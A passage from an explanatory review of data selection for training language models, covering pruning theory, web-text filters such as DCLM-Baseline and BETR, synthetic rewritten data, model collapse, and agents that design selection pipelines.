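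Dohmatob and colleagues use the theory to explain results from other papers on mathematical reasoning. The language model Qwen2.5-32B solved 16.5% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples selected from a pool of 59,000, it solved 56.7%. Fine-tuning on the whole pool gave 53.3%, and on a different collection of 114,000 examples, 50.2%.

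This is suggestive evidence for pruning. The competition has 30 problems, so the 1,000 examples beat the full 59,000 by one problem. The collection of 114,000 differs in the source of its problems and solutions as well as in size. Still, matching the full pool with under 2% of its examples greatly reduces the fine-tuning needed. More data did help on the hardest AIME-level problems, where 1,000 examples gave 28.4%, 10,000 gave 52.1% and a million gave 64.9%. Size was not the only factor there, since the collection of 114,000 gave 47.9%, less than the 10,000 examples did.

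The authors explain this by saying that the model labels typical problems well and the hardest ones poorly. This explanation doesn't fit these projects closely, because a larger model wrote the solutions, as the authors mention elsewhere in the paper.

### What pruning can add to a full pool

A more recent proof seems to favor extreme pruning. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) studies a linear classifier trained with squared loss, the squared difference between the classifier's output and the label. With P examples in N dimensions and P much larger than N, training on the whole pool gives an error of order √(N/P). Keeping only about 2N of the hardest examples reduces this to order N/P.

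For N = 40 and P = 40,000, pruning keeps only 80 examples. Ignoring constants, the error falls from about 0.03 to 0.001. With the constants from the paper's formulas, it falls from about 0.8% to 0.02%.

The improvement is this large because squared loss handles easy examples badly. If the label is +1, an output of 3 is correct and confident, but it is 2 away from the label, so it is penalized as much as the wrong answer −1. Much of the training on the whole pool therefore goes into moving correct outputs closer to their labels. The best examples to keep lie in a thin band just off the boundary, all at nearly the same distance from it, which removes the problem. Training on this band gives an error of about 0.23·N/P, slightly better than the 0.27·N/P from keeping the hardest examples.

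The proof assumes clean labels and a pruner with access to the true boundary. When there are few examples relative to the number of dimensions, Dohmatob finds that such a pruner should keep the easiest 54% of examples, while a poor pruner should discard nothing.

A better loss function achieves the same rate without any pruning. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, analyzed the same problem with the full pool. Squared loss never came close to the best possible error, but logistic loss, a standard choice for classification, came extremely close once they had tuned its regularization. The best possible error is of order N/P, so in Dohmatob's setting pruning compensates for a poor training method and adds no information. A logistic classifier trained on all 40,000 examples would also have an error of order 0.001, without anyone needing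 to know the boundary in advance.

The same limit applies to Sorscher's exponential scaling. If the probe learns only from the pool, no student's error can fall below order N/P. Halving the error therefore takes a pool about twice as large, even if the student trains on very few of its examples.

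## Does choosing or generating data pay when pretraining language models?

The web holds far more text than most training runs can use, so developers have to select some of it. DCLM-Pool, a collection drawn from the public web archive Common Crawl, contains 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), much of it spam, menus and garbled text. Developers usually clean such a pool with simple rules, then rank what remains with a classifier separate from the model they are training.

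### How a web filter works

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the standard method:

1. Collect a small set of wanted text, such as clear answers to questions.
2. Convert these documents, and an equal number of random web documents, into lists of numbers.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. Score the documents in the pool and keep the top share.

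DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filter, takes its wanted text from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and from a collection of instructions and answers.

With an ideal classifier, such a filter scores a kind of document by how much more common it is in the wanted text than on the web, so the pages most typical of the wanted text don't always score highest. Suppose recipes make up 4% of the wanted text and 2% of the web, while physics explanations make up 1% and 0.1%. Recipes score 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67, and physics explanations score 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. The filter keeps physics explanations before recipes, even though recipes are four times as common in the wanted text.

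A strict filter can therefore select text that differs from the wanted text as a whole. Some of the team's models trained on strictly filtered data predicted the wanted text worse than a model trained on the whole pool, yet answered more school science questions correctly. In another test, the team took a classifier's top 20% of the pool and used it as the wanted text for a second classifier. Training on the second classifier's top 1% gave 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for training on the first classifier's 20%. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filters help mainly by removing bad text. Filters can also select for irrelevant features. One wanted set had short documents, and its classifier favored short pages.

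### Aiming a filter at benchmarks

Developers usually judge filters by benchmark scores and revise them until the scores improve. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, instead select documents that resemble benchmark questions. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), uses example questions from ten standard benchmarks, nearly all from the benchmarks' training sets. It ranks 10 million web documents by their similarity to each question, and a document's score is its best rank across all the questions. A simple classifier is trained to predict which documents score in the top 10%, then used to rank the whole pool.

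The team trained over 500 models using between 10^19 and 10^22 arithmetic operations (FLOPs). Models trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much training compute as models trained on data selected by BETR to reach the same average score. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline needed about 2.1 times as much.

These figures favor BETR because it selects text that resembles the tests. The team therefore also had it select text resembling 39 other benchmarks that did not overlap with the ten. The table shows compute multipliers over no filtering on the ten benchmarks, and average scores on the other 39 for models with 7 billion parameters. The experiments used two web pools, DCLM-RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC.

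| Filter | Multiplier, RefinedWeb | Multiplier, Nemotron | Other 39, RefinedWeb | Other 39, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 44.2 | 45.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.6 | 1.9 | 46.3 | 50.4 |
| BETR aimed at the other 39 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 46.4 | 50.6 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 4.7 | 4.7 | 44.2 | 48.5 |

BETR beat DCLM-Baseline on the ten benchmarks even when it targeted different ones. When it targeted the ten, it did worse than DCLM-Baseline on the other 39, and with RefinedWeb data it did no better on those 39 than no filter.

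The averages also combine very different results on individual tasks. On RefinedWeb, BETR aimed at the other 39 benchmarks had a compute multiplier of 13.5 on easy science questions but only 0.5 on questions about everyday physical situations, so filtering doubled the compute needed there.

### Using the learner's current state

BETR ranks the pool once, before training. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) selects text throughout pretraining, as JEST and ActiveCLIP do for image-text models. At each step, it estimates how each candidate would change the model's weights and favors candidates whose changes would reduce the model's loss on a reference set. To preserve variety, it samples candidates at random, giving better ones a higher chance, and penalizes those that duplicate earlier picks.

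In tests with GPT-2 XL, an older model design, and the web dataset FineWeb, OPUS scored an average of 2.2 points higher than random selection across ten benchmarks and cut computation eightfold. It uses rough estimates of the weight changes, which keeps the added compute to 4.7%. These results are the most direct support for Gwern's claim in language-model pretraining. However, the reference set is web text that resembles benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from the same targeting that BETR uses.

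Selecting for variety alone gains less. In *Spokes*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) selected documents that would change a small model's weights in as many different ways as possible, then trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. This beat random sampling by 0.4 points on one pool and 0.5 on FineWeb. Combining variety with a quality score raised the gains to 1.5 and 1.4 points. The reported differences imply that the quality score alone did 0.5 points better than random sampling on the first pool and 0.5 points worse on FineWeb.

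### Does the best filter loosen with compute?

The idea that the right filter depends on the compute budget comes from image-text models. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) applied a popular filter that keeps about 10% of the data to a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. The filter improved average accuracy by 7.5 points when training processed 128 million pairs, counting repeats, but after about 450 million, the unfiltered pool did better. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, and repeats had lost most of their value, while the model trained on the unfiltered pool had seen each pair only three or four times.

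Mizrahi and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models trained without repeating any text. For RefinedWeb, the best percentage of the data to keep was about 0.006 × C^0.14, where C is the training compute in FLOPs. This gives 4% at 10^20 FLOPs and 10% at 10^23. For Nemotron-CC, the fit was 0.00004 × C^0.25, which gives 4% and 22% at the same compute levels. They suggest that larger models can extract useful information from noisier but more varied text.

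The evidence for this trend is still weak. These fits come from models trained with at most about 6×10^21 FLOPs, so the values at 10^23 are extrapolations. Nait Saada and colleagues varied the share of data kept across several model sizes and training lengths, and found no clear trend after accounting for noise. They suspect extrapolation explains the disagreement. In most cases, their filters also selected text similar to general collections of good text, whereas BETR selects text similar to benchmark questions.

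### When no filter works best

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked how good a model can get from a fixed pool of data when compute isn't a constraint. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl, from 670 million to 10 billion tokens, often for many epochs. On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with the text kept by each of five filters.

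| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Documents without too much repeated text | 45.3% |
| English | Documents that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb text after removal of duplicates and low-scoring documents | 2.1% |

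The comparison used average loss on three other text collections. For the smallest model, the unfiltered pool looked unlikely ever to catch up with the first four filters. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered pool overtook all five filters after enough training, and earlier for larger models. Benchmark results were noisier but showed roughly the same trend.

DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because 2.1% of the sample is only about 14 million tokens. In a repeat of the test with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, the unfiltered pool still did better, given a large enough model and enough training.

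The team then added two kinds of junk to the pool. The first, random strings of letters arranged like words, hurt small models, but the gap mostly closed as models grew. The second was additional web documents with their words in random order. With 330 million parameters, models trained on the pool plus shuffled documents eventually did better than models trained on the pool alone, except when the shuffled text was eight times the size of the pool. The team expected that models trained on that mixture would also do better with more training.

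Shuffled documents still carry information. A scrambled version of "The capital of France is Paris" keeps "France" and "Paris" together, and the pool may not contain that fact anywhere else. The experiment therefore shows that large models can learn from very poor text, but not that poor text is as useful as the same amount of good text.

Larger pools need much more training before the unfiltered text outperforms the filtered text. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one epoch on a pool of 670 million tokens, three on 2 billion and ten on 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer epochs. Extrapolating from these results, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool would outperform training on the text kept by the RefinedWeb filter at around 10^30 FLOPs. That is about 2,000 times the 5×10^26 FLOPs they estimate for current frontier training runs.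 The extrapolation is to a pool 24,000 times larger than the largest they tested, and it does not cover stricter filters such as DCLM-Baseline.

These results are compatible with BETR, which improves the result for a given amount of compute when fresh text is unlimited, whereas Mohri and colleagues look for the best result from a limited pool, where filtering means training repeatedly on what is left. Both find that larger compute budgets favor looser filters, although BETR's fits are little help in determining when filtering should stop. Taken literally, they predict that keeping all the data becomes best at about 4×10^25 FLOPs for Nemotron-CC and 10^30 for RefinedWeb, but Mizrahi and colleagues warn that the formula may fail near 100%.

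Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important while compute is scarce. They tested only one standard type of model, without fine-tuning or any planned ordering of the data, and their small samples contained fewer duplicates than the full web would. They also expect plausible falsehoods to do more damage than gibberish, since a model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn the wrong capital. In a brief check of web pages on four academic subjects, pages that supported the correct answer to a test question outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

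### Text that models write

Developers can also have a model rewrite web pages or produce new text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of synthetic text with unfiltered web text, using over 1,000 trained models. A model with 7 billion parameters rewrote web pages in clear prose or as questions and answers, and wrote textbook chapters on topics taken from the web.

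Replacing a third of the web text with rewritten pages let models reach the same loss with 5 to 10 times fewer tokens when the data budget was large. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone was notably worse. In a finer search, the best share of clear-prose rewrites was consistently about 30%. The best share of questions and answers fell from about 50% to 30% as models and datasets grew. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs.

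The 5-to-10-fold saving doesn't count the compute used to write the text. Suppose running a 1-billion-parameter model on one token takes one unit of compute, so training it on one token takes three. The model that writes the text is larger and needs about seven units to read a token and seven to write one. If a third of the training tokens are rewrites as long as their sources, writing adds almost five units per training token. The saving in total compute is then roughly two- to fourfold, or more if several models train on the rewritten text. Because the comparison is with unfiltered text, it also doesn't show how much a good filter would have gained by itself.

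The choice of pages to rewrite may matter as much as the rewriting. Nemotron-CC includes 1.9 trillion tokens of rewritten text, with the best pages rewritten in five styles and the worst only once. In a test by Mizrahi and colleagues, a model trained only on the rewritten part scored 60.6 on the ten benchmarks, versus 55.6 for the original pages and 59.5 for the full mixture. They did not remove test questions from this pool, because the usual check for matching phrases can't detect reworded questions.

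*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports similar savings for a model with 8 billion parameters. When trained on rephrased text, the model needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the result of training on 180 billion tokens from RedPajama, a web dataset. That is 7.7 times fewer tokens than with RedPajama, but only 2.7 times fewer than with an earlier synthetic dataset.

Kang and colleagues found that a model with 8 billion parameters generated more useful text than one with 3 billion, but a model with 70 billion gave no further improvement and sometimes did worse.

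### Generating and choosing hard examples

In these experiments, the writing model's output isn't adapted to the learner's weaknesses. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, try to generate examples that are currently hard for the learner. The usual alternative is to generate a large dataset and prune the easy examples, which wastes compute on the discarded ones. They report better scaling with significantly fewer examples and training steps. Their method is close to the top of Gwern's ladder, though a separate generator creates the data.

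In one common reinforcement learning method, a model attempts each problem eight times, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens about 66% of the time when the model's success rate is 95%, but less than 1% of the time when it is 50%. Developers therefore favor problems that the model solves only sometimes. These problems change as the model improves, so choosing them is a form of active learning.

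### Model collapse

Repeatedly training a model on its own output can make it worse, an effect called model collapse. One cause is the loss of rare material. If a fact appears in one document in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 documents misses it about 37% of the time. A model trained on that sample can't reproduce the fact in the data it generates for the next model, and each new generation can lose more.

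Kang and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work by Elvis Dohmatob and others, in which synthetic text could cause collapse even at 1% of the training data. In Kang's experiments, rewritten pages caused no such decline, perhaps because each rewrite starts from a real page. The team's fits predict that mixing rewritten pages with web text would lower the best achievable loss. Textbook-style text showed signs of collapse, especially with small amounts of data. The experiments covered only one generation of synthetic text, and the theory predicts the most damage over repeated generations.

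Filtering can counter collapse by adding information that the generator lacks. For example, a program that checks answers to generated math problems can remove errors before the generator trains on them. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyzes this process for linear regression, where a verifier discards some synthetic examples before each round of training. Filtering reduces random error but can introduce the verifier's own bias. Whether the next model improves depends on that bias, the verifier's strictness and the number of synthetic examples.

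### Agents that design the selection

AI agents can now design the rules for selecting data. In *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a program that selects documents using features such as word statistics and how predictable the text is. It trains a small test model on the selected text, checks the result and revises the program. In an overnight search, the agent found a program that beat existing human-designed pipelines and also improved benchmark results at larger scales. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) uses a similar loop to design a separate cleaning strategy for each of the hundreds of categories in a data pool. The effective strategies tended to use concrete criteria with measurable thresholds.

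These agents choose data for another model, but they use feedback from test runs, which makes them closer than a fixed filter to the experimenting agent Gwern describes.

The agents also need guidance to explore widely. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) tested coding agents on selecting examples for fine-tuning models that handle images and text. Within ten rounds, the agents matched strong published methods, but they mostly adjusted their existing approach instead of trying new ones, even when they had research papers. When required to adapt a published method in every round, one agent devised a policy that beat strong published methods with a tenth of the data.
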